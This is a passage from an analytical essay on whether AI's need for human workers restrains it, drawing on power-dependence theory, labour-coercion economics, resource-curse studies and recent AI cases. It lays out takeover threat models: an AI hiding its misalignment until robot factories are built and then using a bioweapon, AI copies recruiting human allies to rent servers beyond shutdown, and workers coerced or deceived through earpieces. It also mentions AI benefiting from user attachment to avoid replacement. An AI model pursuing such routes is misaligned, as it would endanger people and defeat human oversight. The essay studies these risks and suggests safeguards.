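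One objection to this view is that people could see the factories an AI was waiting for. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes how an AI might try to get around this. It would first take control of a single country, ruling through human figureheads, and then spend about a year building robots there, with chip factories as the main difficulty. The country would be most vulnerable to attack during that year. The robot industry would also have to grow until it was comparable in size to the world economy, which would be hard to hide even underground.

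Slow supply lines are a problem for an AI that attacks early, because it must rebuild from what it can find, although it has nobody left to hide from. Visibility matters more for an AI that waits, since it can have as many factories as it wants only if people let them be built.

### The order of events in *AI 2027*

In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025, people are eager to build the factories. In the darker of its two endings, the fictional American company OpenBrain keeps racing against China despite signs that its AI is misaligned. By December 2027, the AI advises senior officials and has become almost indispensable to them. It could attempt a coup, but people could probably still shut it down, so it prefers to gain influence by giving excellent advice. The narrator later says this was probably the last month in which people had any plausible chance of controlling their own future.

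The robots come afterwards, from special economic zones for new factories that America and China set up in 2028. Each government believes it needs the zones to keep up with the other. Workers who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high pay, and the AI instructs them in every detail of construction through phones and smart glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month. This economy would double in about a year on its own, but it grows faster because it can trade with the ordinary human economy.

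In AI 2027, the AI kills everyone with a biological weapon once there are enough robots, then carries on industrializing. Loss of control comes first, then the robots, then extinction. The restraint Heninger describes holds throughout the middle stage, since the AI keeps people alive and pays them well as long as it needs their labour. People can see the factories but believe they are for defence against a foreign enemy.

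This scenario is not evidence that events will happen in this order. AI 2027 says that its team explored many other branches and is not particularly attached to this one. Its other ending, in which OpenBrain slows down, leaves people in control. The scenario does offer a concrete example of people watching the factories go up and misjudging whom those factories will serve.

### Companies find the other sources

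In Emerson's theory, a party becomes self-sufficient through one balancing operation, finding other sources of what it needs. In his example, child B had to look for new playmates, but the companies that own AI can do the searching for it.

Those companies also depend on their workers. A chip maker needs its engineers, who can ask for higher pay, strike or leave for a competitor. If robots could do the engineers' work, the company would have more power over the engineers, even if the AI controlling the robots had no goals. At first, then, automation moves power from workers to owners rather than to AI.

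The owners' motive also limits how much alignment can help. Even if developers trained an AI never to seek independence from people, and it obeyed, its owners would still automate the power plants and factories whenever doing so was profitable. Safety would then depend entirely on the AI's goals. If the training had failed, or a less trustworthy AI took over the same machines, the AI in control would not be restrained by a need for people to maintain them.

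A new source also must not depend on people. If robots repair a data centre but technicians repair the robots, AI still needs technicians. Its dependence ends when every such chain, from the mine to the chip, runs without people. The company that automates the last job may not know it, because it sees its own factory and its suppliers' prices and has no particular reason to ask who still works at a mine four steps up the supply chain.

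## The view that AI could gain control while it still needs people

An AI might be able to take control before companies had automated all the work it depends on, such as mining, because it could need people's work without needing their consent. A king depends on farmers for food, yet he may still rule them. If they all stopped working, he would go hungry, but the first farmer to stop risks being the only one he punishes.

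In Emerson's terms, the farmers have a lot of power over the king because he depends on them. But the king can have even more power over the farmers if they depend on him to provide seed, protect them or refrain from burning down their houses. An AI could get people to work for it by paying, persuading, deceiving or threatening them. Workers it pays or persuades can still refuse. Those it deceives don't know what they would be refusing, and those it threatens expect to be harmed if they refuse.

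### Allies who rent the servers

Holden Karnofsky makes a version of this argument in his Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He asks whether AI could overthrow people, not whether it would want to. He assumes that the AI systems are no cleverer than skilled humans and have no bodies, but cooperate with one another against humanity.

The AIs' advantage is that many copies can work at once. Suppose that training the first human-level AI takes 10^30 calculations and that running one copy takes 10^14 calculations per second. The computing used for training would then be enough to run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. It could instead run 300 million copies for a year each.

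Karnofsky agrees that trying to switch off the servers would make a takeover harder, but he thinks such a large number of AI systems would probably find somewhere safe from shutdown. They could recruit human allies through deception, threats or honest promises of better treatment once AI was in charge. The allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names, so the authorities would see only a human business. The AI systems could then earn money, recruit more people and grow strong enough that governments would hesitate to attack them, as governments hesitate to attack many small countries today.

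All of this could happen while AI still depended on people. The allies' servers would run on electricity from ordinary power stations, and people would still have to make the chips. The power station staff would have as much power over the AI as before, in Emerson's sense, but they would see no reason to use it because they would think they were supplying an ordinary customer. The AI would need a few people to help it deliberately, while millions more would help unknowingly by doing their usual jobs.

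The argument is weaker once the takeover attempt is no longer secret. A government that recognised the threat could cut off the electricity, and the AI would then need the cooperation of many people who had never chosen to be its allies. For this stage, Karnofsky's argument relies on the AI systems having already developed robots and advanced weapons. He expects some warning signs, but doubts that they would be enough for people to stop a takeover early. He notes that in civil wars and revolutions, people start fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to act together and win.

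### Workers with earpieces

Cotra asked Lee to imagine a more open arrangement, in which a thousand people sustain a population of AI systems by doing unskilled physical work alongside millions of robots. The people would wear cameras on their heads, and the AI would direct them through earpieces. They would not need a chip engineer's training, because the AI would already have that knowledge.

Such an arrangement would change the workers' position as well as their number. The unwritten knowledge that Heninger's argument relies on protects people with rare skills the most. If workers only follow instructions, almost anyone with two good hands can replace them. The AI would still need some workers, but it would hardly depend on any particular one.

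Lee agreed that an AI could in theory run a whole society this way, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. But he thought it would take tens of millions of workers, because the jobs that robots can't finish are scattered across the world, such as those at a mine in Chile. He also thought, or at least hoped, that people wouldn't put up with it.

Many warehouse workers already accept directions from software, which guides them from shelf to shelf through headsets, and in *AI 2027* workers accept constant instruction in return for very high pay. Lee is presumably objecting to a machine that runs the whole society, which workers might not notice from inside one factory. If they did notice, their response would depend on what they stood to lose by refusing and whether they expected others to refuse too.

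Cotra is especially concerned about the point at which AI needs only thousands or hundreds of people, because a few people whom it has coerced, or who have willingly changed sides, could then determine whether a takeover succeeds. If Lee is right that AI would need tens of millions, it could not rely on a small group of recruits. But human rulers have governed populations of that size without asking for their consent, so the number alone is not much protection.

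### How far persuasion goes

An AI that wanted willing workers would have to be persuasive, and there is good evidence that today's systems are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. They were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

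AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about a neutral topic. Elite debaters, including four world champions, raised it by 8.3 points, and by 9.7 after coaching that included practice against the AI. Professional canvassers raised it by 6.9 points. The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human reply length and speed, the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

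In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. A conversation with the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, while a conversation with a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 points. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, the AI had no detectable effect on what people gave from a new bonus.

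Giving away part of an unexpected pound is very different from working for an AI every day. Because the effect faded, one good conversation is also unlikely to produce a loyal worker. But an AI that directed people through earpieces could talk to them all day, and the experiments did not test whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect. The participants had also volunteered and had little reason to be on their guard, unlike workers who suspected that an AI was trying to take over.

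The ability to hire people does not by itself give an AI agent control over them. Someone who runs an errand for an AI can take the money and turn down the next job, as with any other client. Workers who wanted to stop but carried on would be better evidence of control.

### Why scarce labour can lead to serfdom

An AI that badly needed workers might coerce them rather than offer them good terms. The economist Evsey Domar argued in "The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom: A Hypothesis" (1970) that landowners gain most from forcing people to work when labour is scarce.

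Suppose a family can grow 100 sacks of grain a year on land that is free for anyone to farm. No landowner can hire the family for less than 100 sacks, because the family could grow that much on its own, so the landowner gets nothing from owning land. If the government forbids the family to leave, and the family can survive on 50 sacks, the landowner can take the other 50. Domar concluded that free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work can't all exist together, although any two of them can.

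His main example was Russia. From the late fifteenth century the rulers of Moscow fought long wars and paid their soldiers in land, which was worth little without peasants to farm it. Meanwhile, the conquest of the Volga region opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country in large numbers. Landowners competed fiercely for those who remained. The government responded by restricting the freedom to move of peasants, who had been free before 1550 and were serfs by about 1650.

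The scarcity of workers did not produce serfdom on its own. The American North also had plenty of land and few workers, but became a region of family farms. Domar treated the government's behaviour as a separate factor that his model could not predict, and he admitted that free land was neither necessary nor sufficient for serfdom.

The Black Death was a particular problem for Domar. It killed so many people after 1348 that labour in England became scarce, yet serfdom did not return. He suggested that landowners could not agree on whether peasants should be free to move, because those who had lost the most peasants hoped to attract new ones, while those who had lost the fewest wanted to keep theirs.

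Karnofsky assumes that AI systems would cooperate. If they instead competed for human workers, some would gain from letting workers change employers. Workers would lose that protection if the systems acted together, however scarce the workers were.

In Domar's account, serfdom ends when the population grows and land runs short, because wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a serf. Owning people then becomes pointless, and they become free as long as they stay poor. Similarly, if robots became plentiful, an AI could have little reason to force people to work, but people could also be unable to earn much by working for it.

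### Two opposite effects of scarcity

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011), Daron Acemoglu and Alexander Wolitzky use a model to explain why scarce labour sometimes leads to coercion and sometimes to freedom. In the model, an employer decides how much to spend on "guns", which stand for any means of making workers worse off if they refuse a job. The employer also offers a contract, with a wage if the work succeeds and possibly a punishment if it fails. The worker can accept the contract or run away.

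With u for what the worker could get elsewhere and g for the harm the employer can inflict on someone who leaves, a worker who refuses ends up with

u − g

The guns therefore lower the worker's disagreement point. If the worker could get 10 elsewhere and the employer can inflict a harm of 4, refusing is worth only 6. The employer can then cut the wage for success by 4 for a given level of effort, without having to carry out the threat.

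The employer pays the wage only when the work succeeds, so cutting the wage saves more when success is more likely. If the work succeeds half the time, cutting the wage by 4 saves 2 on average, and if it succeeds nine times out of ten, it saves 3.6. More effort makes success more likely, so employers who want more effort use more force. In the model, they keep adding force until the cost of a little more equals the probability of success.

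When workers become scarce, less gets produced, so the price of the product rises and each worker's effort is worth more to the employer. That encourages coercion, as Domar thought. But wages outside the coercive part of the economy also rise, so workers have more to gain by escaping.

In the model, employers use less force when workers have better jobs available elsewhere. Workers with good alternatives are expensive to push to high effort, so employers settle for less effort. They then pay the wage for success less often, so force saves them less money. Labor scarcity increases coercion overall only if it raises the price of the product by more than it improves the workers' alternatives.

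Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why peasants fared so differently across Europe. In Western Europe, the loss of population after the Black Death probably gave peasants much better alternatives. They could go to the cities or, according to an argument summarised in VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, take over vacant farms. In Eastern Europe, where serfdom later became harsher as the population fell, cities were few and weak, so peasants had nowhere to go. Western demand for grain and other farm goods also kept prices high, which made peasants' labour valuable.

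Klein and Ogilvie, in *Was Domar Right?*, tested Domar's theory on 11,349 serf villages in Bohemia in 1757. On balance, villages with more land per worker had more coercion, although the effect weakened as land per worker rose. Bohemia already had serfdom, so the study is better evidence of how harshly landlords treated serfs than of why free people become serfs.

The model suggests that people can't count on being valuable to AI to protect them. Other things equal, a worker whose labour is worth more to an employer faces more coercion, so a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer. Skills that are valuable everywhere help the worker by improving their alternatives (u), but skills useful to only one employer can leave the worker worse off. A technician who could maintain an AI's chip factory but do little else would be valuable and have poor alternatives, the combination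 that leads to the most coercion in the model.

However, workers can anticipate this. They have little reason to acquire skills that would expose them to more force, and they may sabotage the employer's equipment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky suggest that this is why coercion is more common in unskilled, exhausting work than in work that relies on specialised skill or care. An AI that needed its engineers to keep learning new skills might therefore do better to pay them well than to coerce them. Workers who only followed instructions through an earpiece would not have this advantage.

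### Why people who can punish often don't

An AI that could threaten its workers might still choose not to. The sociologist Linda Molm studied a similar choice in the laboratory. She points out that theorists of social exchange had largely left punishment out of their accounts, and she wanted to know whether the power to hurt a partner works the same way as the power to reward one.

In Molm's experiments, people could reward and punish each other. They could not negotiate, change their network or escape a partner's punishments, and dealing with one partner meant passing over another. Some had an advantage in rewards because they had better alternatives, while others had an advantage in punishment.

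People with an advantage in rewards used it without having to plan to. When they dealt with a second partner, the first went without rewards, like child B when A went off to play with C, and so had a reason to offer more. Molm (1997) explains in *The structural determination of power use* that an advantage in punishment doesn't work this way, because someone has to decide to hurt a partner who has failed to provide a reward. When she arranged the experiment so that either kind of advantage led people to use it, the two had equal effects.

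Otherwise, even participants with a strong incentive to coerce their partners rarely punished them, and they tended to give up before punishment could change the partner's behaviour. In *Dependence and risk*, another chapter of her 1997 book, Molm explains that punishment was risky and that people who depended on a partner for rewards were afraid of losing what they already had. Norms of fairness also held them back. When Molm removed the risk of retaliation, people used coercion more, and it became more effective.

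This somewhat supports the view that an AI's need for people restrains it, since an AI that relied on its workers would also have something to lose by threatening them. But this restraint came from the risk that the partner would retaliate, so it would weaken if workers could not retaliate. An AI also might not share people's norms of fairness.

AI might also be better than people at carrying out threats. In another experiment, participants dealt with computer-simulated partners that followed fixed rules for punishing anyone who withheld a reward. Partners that punished strongly and consistently got the most rewards, without provoking more retaliation. People rarely behave so consistently, but software easily can. But the participants were playing for small stakes in a laboratory and could not quit or organise a strike, whereas real workers may be able to do both.

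### What would keep needed workers safe

Workers need somewhere to go that the AI doesn't control. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, a worker who runs away may end up with another coercive employer, and the more likely that is, the less running away is worth. If the chance is one half, each unit of force that employers typically use lowers the value of leaving by one unit, and if the chance is nine in ten, by nine units. An AI that controlled most of the world's economy would leave its workers almost no alternatives, while one that controlled a single factory would leave them many.

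Coercion also has to stay difficult. How difficult it is depends on technology and law, including whether forced labour is legal and whether the courts and police are willing to stop it. A king has to pay and feed his guards, and they may side with the farmers. An AI without robots would need human guards too, but it could easily watch every worker through the cameras it used to direct them. Keeping the police and armed forces out of an AI's control would therefore protect workers even while their labour was in great demand.

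Finally, workers must be able to hurt the AI by stopping work, and the AI must expect them to do it. For this, they must know whom they are working for, unlike the power station staff in Karnofsky's story. They must also be hard to replace, or stop in large enough numbers that replacing them would take too long. A thousand people with earpieces might be essential as a group, but if each expected the others to keep working, the AI would only have to threaten one at a time.

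## The view that people's growing dependence on AI matters more

Most of the argument so far has concerned the power people have because AI needs them. In Emerson's theory, people's dependence on AI also gives AI power over them. An AI has little reason to threaten people who already can't manage without it, and its power over them can grow even if it needs people as much as ever and has no wish to control anyone.

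Suppose a hospital would lose £5 million by switching off the AI system that schedules its operations. The hospital is better off keeping the system if its faults will cost less than that. The hospital then closes its old scheduling office, and the loss from switching off rises to £20 million. It will now tolerate much worse faults, although the system did nothing to bring this about and still needs electricity and technicians.

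Writers concerned about dependence on AI worry about two different processes. People and organisations may lose the ability to work without AI, which gives power to the AI or to whoever supplies it. Governments and companies may also stop needing people's work, which would take away the power people have over them. The two could easily happen together, but evidence for one is only weak evidence for the other.

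### Losing the ability to work without AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how people could lose control of AI without any AI trying to take it. The process begins with competition, as companies that refuse to let AI guide their decisions fall behind those that allow it. Once AI-managed firms set the pace, their rivals need still more AI to keep up. AI writes emails and handles paperwork at first, then runs projects and departments, and eventually manages supply chains too large for any person to follow.

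After a while, the arrangement becomes hard to undo. Switching AI off would endanger the markets and infrastructure that people depend on, and people have lost the skills they would need to take over. Governments are also under pressure to use AI in defence, since an army without it would lose to an army with it. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI to gain power through a series of small decisions that each save time or money, rather than through a dramatic coup.

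In Emerson's terms, competition increases how much a company wants AI, while the loss of skills removes the alternative to using it. The loss of skills can matter more than how heavily people use AI. Two hospitals might both have AI read every scan, but one keeps enough radiologists to take over within an hour and the other has let them go. If the system failed, only the second would have to turn patients away.

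Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI with the power grid, which people cannot shut off without immense harm. The comparison is also somewhat reassuring. People in rich countries can hardly live without electricity, yet electricity companies don't rule them, partly because governments regulate those companies and partly because the grid has no goals. Dependence creates power in Emerson's sense, but using that power to get people to do something requires the ability to attach conditions to the supply.

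The grid, however, only supplies electricity, while the AI that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe makes decisions for its customers. It could favour one supplier over another, or its maker's products over a competitor's, without anyone threatening to cut off the service. To resist this, a customer would have to notice the bias and be able to work without the AI, and a company that has lost its own experts may be unable to do either.

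### Governments and companies that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that governments and economies serve people fairly well, though far from perfectly. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work. The second reason is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society that didn't need people.

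A government needs its citizens to earn the money it taxes and to serve as its officials, police and soldiers. Even a dictator needs people to staff the security services. If the government treats the population too badly, the army may overthrow it or stand aside while others do, and individual officers may refuse orders. Governments have also had a reason to provide schools and extend political rights, because they needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers.

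AI could weaken all of these ties. A government could tax the profits of AI companies instead of wages, use AI to watch for unrest, and send autonomous weapons in place of soldiers. Companies would need fewer workers, and if wages fell, fewer of their customers would be ordinary households. The change could be very large. Kulveit and his co-authors note that about 60% of American GDP has gone to pay for labour for over a century, and that consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP.

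Emerson's story of the three children fits this process well. The government is child A, its citizens are child B, and AI is the newcomer, C. The citizens want roads, schools and protection as much as before, but the government needs them less. In this version, the power that citizens lose goes to the government or to the owners of AI companies. Kulveit and colleagues think much of it could end up with the AI systems themselves, because their work would be too fast and complicated for people to oversee.

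In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to break the social contract by removing powerful organisations' economic reasons to care about ordinary people. They name this problem after the "resource curse", the idea that countries rich in oil or minerals often end up worse governed. But they also think people can choose to develop technologies that keep them relevant.

The law professor Stephen Holmes argues in *The AI curse* that this could happen even if people remained useful, because it is enough for those in power to depend on them less. He describes a society in which most people live on a payment from wealth they neither own nor govern. They could still be the economy's customers, but they would have no work or taxes to withhold. Kulveit and his co-authors see the same difficulty in using the state to share out the wealth that AI produces. The payments would replace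 people's lost wages, but they would also give the government economic leverage over its citizens and leave citizens with less influence over the government.

Some of the ties that Holmes lists would survive automation. Industrial cities built sewers and supplied clean water partly because disease spread from poor districts to rich ones, and it would still spread if robots did the work. The risk of infection gives the rich a reason to keep their poorer neighbours free of disease, but little reason to let them vote.

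A common objection is that people in democracies would still have their votes. Retired people do no paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, presumably in part because they vote. So a group can keep its political influence after it stops working. But pensioners live in countries where the police, the soldiers and most taxpayers are working people, many of them the pensioners' own children. Their example doesn't show how much influence voters would have if a government could ignore an election result and still have an income and an obedient army. Kulveit and his co-authors fear that voters would have much less, since the government would lose little by removing people's rights.

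### The evidence from oil states

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test. Oil brings in a lot of money and employs few people, so the government of an oil state can manage without taxing its citizens much. If governments listen to citizens because they need their taxes, oil states should be less democratic than other countries.

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested this with data on 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. He scored each country's government from 0 to 10, with 10 the most democratic, and measured its oil wealth by its fuel exports as a share of GDP. He estimated how oil wealth was related to democracy five years later. He controlled for the country's income, the Muslim share of its population, its earlier level of democracy and whether it belonged to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

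Countries that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Ross estimated that oil would lower a country's democracy score by 1.5 points if it was as reliant on oil exports as Nigeria or Kuwait, where they were about 45% of GDP. The effect was much larger in poor countries. He calculated the effect of finding a field worth $10 billion a year in a country of 20 million people with no oil exports. Within five years, the country's score would fall by 0.93 points if its average income was $800 and by 0.16 points if it was $8,000.

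Ross also found that exports of metals and other minerals, which likewise need few workers, had an effect similar to oil's. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ many more people and bring the government less money, had no such effect. This pattern fits the idea that governments become less accountable when they need fewer of their people, and it is the part of his study most relevant to AI.

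The evidence about taxes is more mixed. Countries that raised more of their revenue from taxes on people and companies were more democratic, and allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by 17%. But the link with taxes disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier instead of one. He also found some support for the idea that oil pays for patronage and for larger military budgets, but each explained even less of oil's effect than taxes did.

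A more serious problem is that oil states differ from other countries in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia and Denmark had very different histories long before either produced oil. When Ross allowed for the separate history of the Arabian Peninsula, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60%, though it remained statistically significant. In a footnote he reports a stricter test, which in effect compares each country only with itself at different times, and there the effect was no longer significant.

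Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo built on this kind of comparison in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They assembled much longer records, some going back to the nineteenth century, to follow countries from before they had oil or mineral income and see whether each became less democratic as it came to rely on that income. They also compared resource-rich countries with neighbours that had few resources, to estimate what might have happened without the oil. They did not find that resource income tended to make countries more authoritarian, and in many of their tests it was associated with more democracy.

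Other researchers have found that the effect depends on the place. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* cites the political scientist Thad Dunning, who found that oil-rich countries in Latin America had been more democratic on average than their neighbours, and that dictatorships there were more likely to become democracies if they had oil. In a later review, Ross still concluded that oil makes authoritarian regimes more durable, according to Climate Diplomacy's summary, *The Politics of the Resource Curse*.

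Together, the studies offer little evidence that a new source of income makes an established democracy collapse. Ross noted in 2001 that large oil discoveries had not visibly harmed democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States. Such income more plausibly helps rulers who are already unaccountable. If AI worked the same way, its first political effect might be to keep existing dictatorships in power.

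AI could reduce a government's dependence on its people more than oil does, however. Oil frees a government from needing its people's taxes, but the government still needs them as soldiers and officials. The Shah of Iran spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, but he fell in 1979 after mass strikes and after the army stopped fighting for his government. A ruler with autonomous weapons might have survived. Haber and Menaldo's results are therefore only weak evidence that people would be safe under a government that needed neither their money nor their obedience. No country has had such a government, so the case for fearing one relies on reasoning about incentives.

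### Replacing Claude at the Pentagon

Dependence among AI's users is easier to observe. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Claude became the first leading AI model to run on the American government's classified networks. Early in 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons.

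Officials openly acknowledged how much they relied on Claude. One told the news outlet Axios in February that disentangling the military from it would be an enormous pain. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products but gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Within hours, OpenAI, a competitor, announced its own agreement for classified work. The dispute between Anthropic and the government then moved to the courts.

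The six months are a rough measure of dependence, since an office that could replace its supplier overnight would not need them. That dependence gave Anthropic enough power to hold out for its terms against the world's most powerful military for several weeks. The power was limited, because Anthropic also had a lot to lose and the Pentagon could turn to other companies.

Claude gained nothing that it could use. The company chose which restrictions to defend and did the negotiating. But the case does support Hendrycks and his co-authors on another point. When the Pentagon could not accept one AI supplier, it found another, and nobody in the dispute proposed that the military go back to working without AI.

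### Users who wanted GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed an older model, GPT-4o, from the menu in ChatGPT. Many users were upset. Some had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and they found its replacement cold. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers. In January 2026 it announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February despite further protests. By then, the company said, only 0.1% of users were choosing GPT-4o each day.

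*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) puts ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million people a week, so even 0.1% could be hundreds of thousands of people. They depended heavily on the model but had little power over OpenAI, which could do without them. In August there had been more protesters, and many were paying customers, so OpenAI depended on them more. Emerson's equations describe both outcomes quite well.

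Of these cases, this one also comes closest to an AI gaining something from people's dependence. GPT-4o stayed in service for six more months because people were attached to it. Nothing suggests that it planned this, and no plan was needed. An AI that wanted to avoid replacement could benefit from the same attachment, and its users would campaign for it sincerely. But the attachment protected GPT-4o only until the company decided that its users no longer mattered enough.

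### Reliance in ordinary conversations

The protests are weak evidence of how people behave in private. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, examined 1.5 million conversations people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, and a more capable version rated the rest as showing no, mild, moderate or severe signs of several problems. On a test set, over 95% of the ratings were within one step of human ratings.

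They looked for conversations that might lead people to believe something false, to adopt moral judgements that were not their own, or to act against their own values. Severe risks were rare. The most common, the risk of false beliefs, was severe in 0.076% of conversations, which would still be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. Moderate or severe risks of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

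The researchers rated reliance on the AI separately. In severe cases, people consulted Claude before doing almost anything, even asking whether to shower or eat first, and were anxious about reaching the message limit. The more a user relied on Claude, the more often the conversation carried one of the other risks, and the more often there were signs that the harm had happened. For example, some users sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written and immediately regretted it.

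Emerson's theory predicts this pattern, but the study can't show that reliance was the cause. A crisis may lead someone both to lean heavily on Claude and to judge its advice badly. The researchers saw only single conversations, so they could not follow how one person's reliance changed over several months or detect regret that a user never came back to express.

Their measure also differs from Emerson's. They don't count the loss of a skill as harmful in itself. In their example, someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS can still go where they want. But in Emerson's theory, that person has become dependent on whoever runs the satellites, because they can't fall back on the stars if the signal stops.

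As for who gained power, Claude's words clearly influenced what some people did, but these people had mostly asked for a verdict or a script, and nothing in the study suggests that Claude was steering them towards a goal of its own. Anthropic sets the message limits and the price, and it decides how the next version will respond. It also has a commercial reason to be careless, because users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe risks. A company that trained its models on such ratings could make people more dependent without intending to.

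Companies hold other advantages over users who rely on them. *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* describes a customer who disputes a decision, such as a refused loan. The company can quote years of stored conversations with its AI, and the customer has no comparable record. In principle either side could have the better memory, but in today's markets the firm nearly always does.

### Fallbacks and rival suppliers

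People who are less worried can point out that the Pentagon had another supplier within hours, and that anyone who dislikes one chatbot can try several others. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues that handing work over to AI does not disempower people as long as they can still make the important decisions, replace the system and change the arrangement.

Rival suppliers reduce dependence on any one company. A firm that can choose among five AI companies can bargain over price and leave if the terms get worse. But if all five companies' models share a fault, or all five adopt the same unwelcome condition, the firm is no better off than with one supplier.

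Competing suppliers can also fail together. On 18 November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the world's websites, disrupted ChatGPT and Claude at the same time, so ChatGPT users could not fall back on Claude. Cloudflare said a database change had doubled the size of a file, which its software then could not load. Most traffic was flowing again after about three hours, and everything was back to normal in just under six. Nobody gained power from the accident, because nobody had planned it or could demand anything for ending it, but it showed that users of both chatbots depended on a third company that many of them had probably never heard of.

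The best evidence that a fallback works would come from using it. An organisation could switch off its AI for a day without warning and count how much work still gets done. Suppose an insurer settles 1,000 claims a day with AI and 300 without it. If it can settle only 100 without AI a year later, it has become more dependent, even if it uses AI no more than before. A test of switching to a rival supplier should include transferring the customer's records and adapting the staff's working habits. It should also check that the two suppliers don't rely on the same cloud company.

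Such exercises can still mislead if each organisation does them alone. A hospital might cope with a day's failure by calling in retired radiologists. But if every hospital in the country lost its AI on the same day, they would all be calling the same people. Only a joint exercise, which would be expensive, would reveal this shortage.

Cost is the main reason to doubt that fallbacks will last. Cutting radiologists who spend most of the year waiting for a failure is an obvious way for a hospital short of money to save, and the competition that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe would put hospitals that kept them at a disadvantage. A rule requiring every hospital to keep them would remove that disadvantage, at least within one country. It would be a good sign if organisations kept paying for their fallbacks through several years without a failure.

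Fallbacks of this kind don't help people whose government or employer no longer needs them. A ministry might have three AI suppliers and a tested plan for losing any of them, and still have no use for its former staff. To track this problem, Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. The oil studies suggest adding the share of government revenue that comes from taxing what people earn. If that share fell steadily while the government's income grew, citizens would be losing a source of power over it, even if every AI system worked perfectly and followed its instructions.

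## The view that mutual dependence can be made to last

Some writers think people and AI could go on needing each other even if AI became better than people at every job. Others think the relationship could last only if people build laws or habits to sustain it.

### Why a better worker hires a worse one

The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, grants that AI may one day be better than people at everything. He compares AI to a venture capitalist who types faster than his secretary but still employs the secretary, because typing would take time away from making deals. Economists say the secretary has a comparative advantage in typing, because the secretary gives up much less by doing it.

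Many copies of an AI can work at once, but each needs computing power, which is limited. In Smith's example, a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment or $2,000 in electrical engineering. A human doctor produces $200 in the same appointment. Using the computing for medicine would give up $2,000 of engineering to gain $1,000 of medical care. The best arrangement is for the AI to do the engineering and the person to see the patient, for a total of $2,200, even though the AI is five times better as a doctor.

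Many technologists reply that computing will become so cheap that nobody will need to choose what to use AI for. Smith answers that more AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more on whatever AI does best. This raises the price of those uses, so using AI for what it does worst remains wasteful.

This answer holds only if the best uses of computing stay very valuable. If the computing for one appointment cost $900, a patient who chose the AI would be $100 better off. The human doctor, whose appointment is worth $200, could charge no more than $100. If the computing cost less than $800, the patient would choose the AI even if the human doctor worked for nothing. The doctor would still have a comparative advantage in something, but it might not pay enough to live on.

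Smith expects AI to make people so rich that they would happily pay $2,000 for a human doctor. But he also cites a model by the economists Korinek and Suh in which wages fall suddenly, though not to zero, when machines take over the last task that only people could do. When he republished the essay in 2026, he added a preface stressing that he had called plentiful jobs possible, not guaranteed.

### When AI and people need the same energy

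Motor vehicles replaced horses even though horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, because the city land used for stables and the labour of looking after horses became more valuable for other purposes. Smith takes this as a warning. Unlike computer chips, energy is something people can't live without. If companies could turn any amount of energy into more AI, they might bid up the price of energy until most people could no longer afford fuel or food. Something similar may have happened in India in the late nineteenth century, when growing crops for sale elsewhere is thought to have worsened a famine that killed millions.

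Smith doubts that energy is the main limit on AI. The cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years, while energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be making chips hard to produce. As long as that is true, AI's owners can't get much more computing by taking energy away from people.

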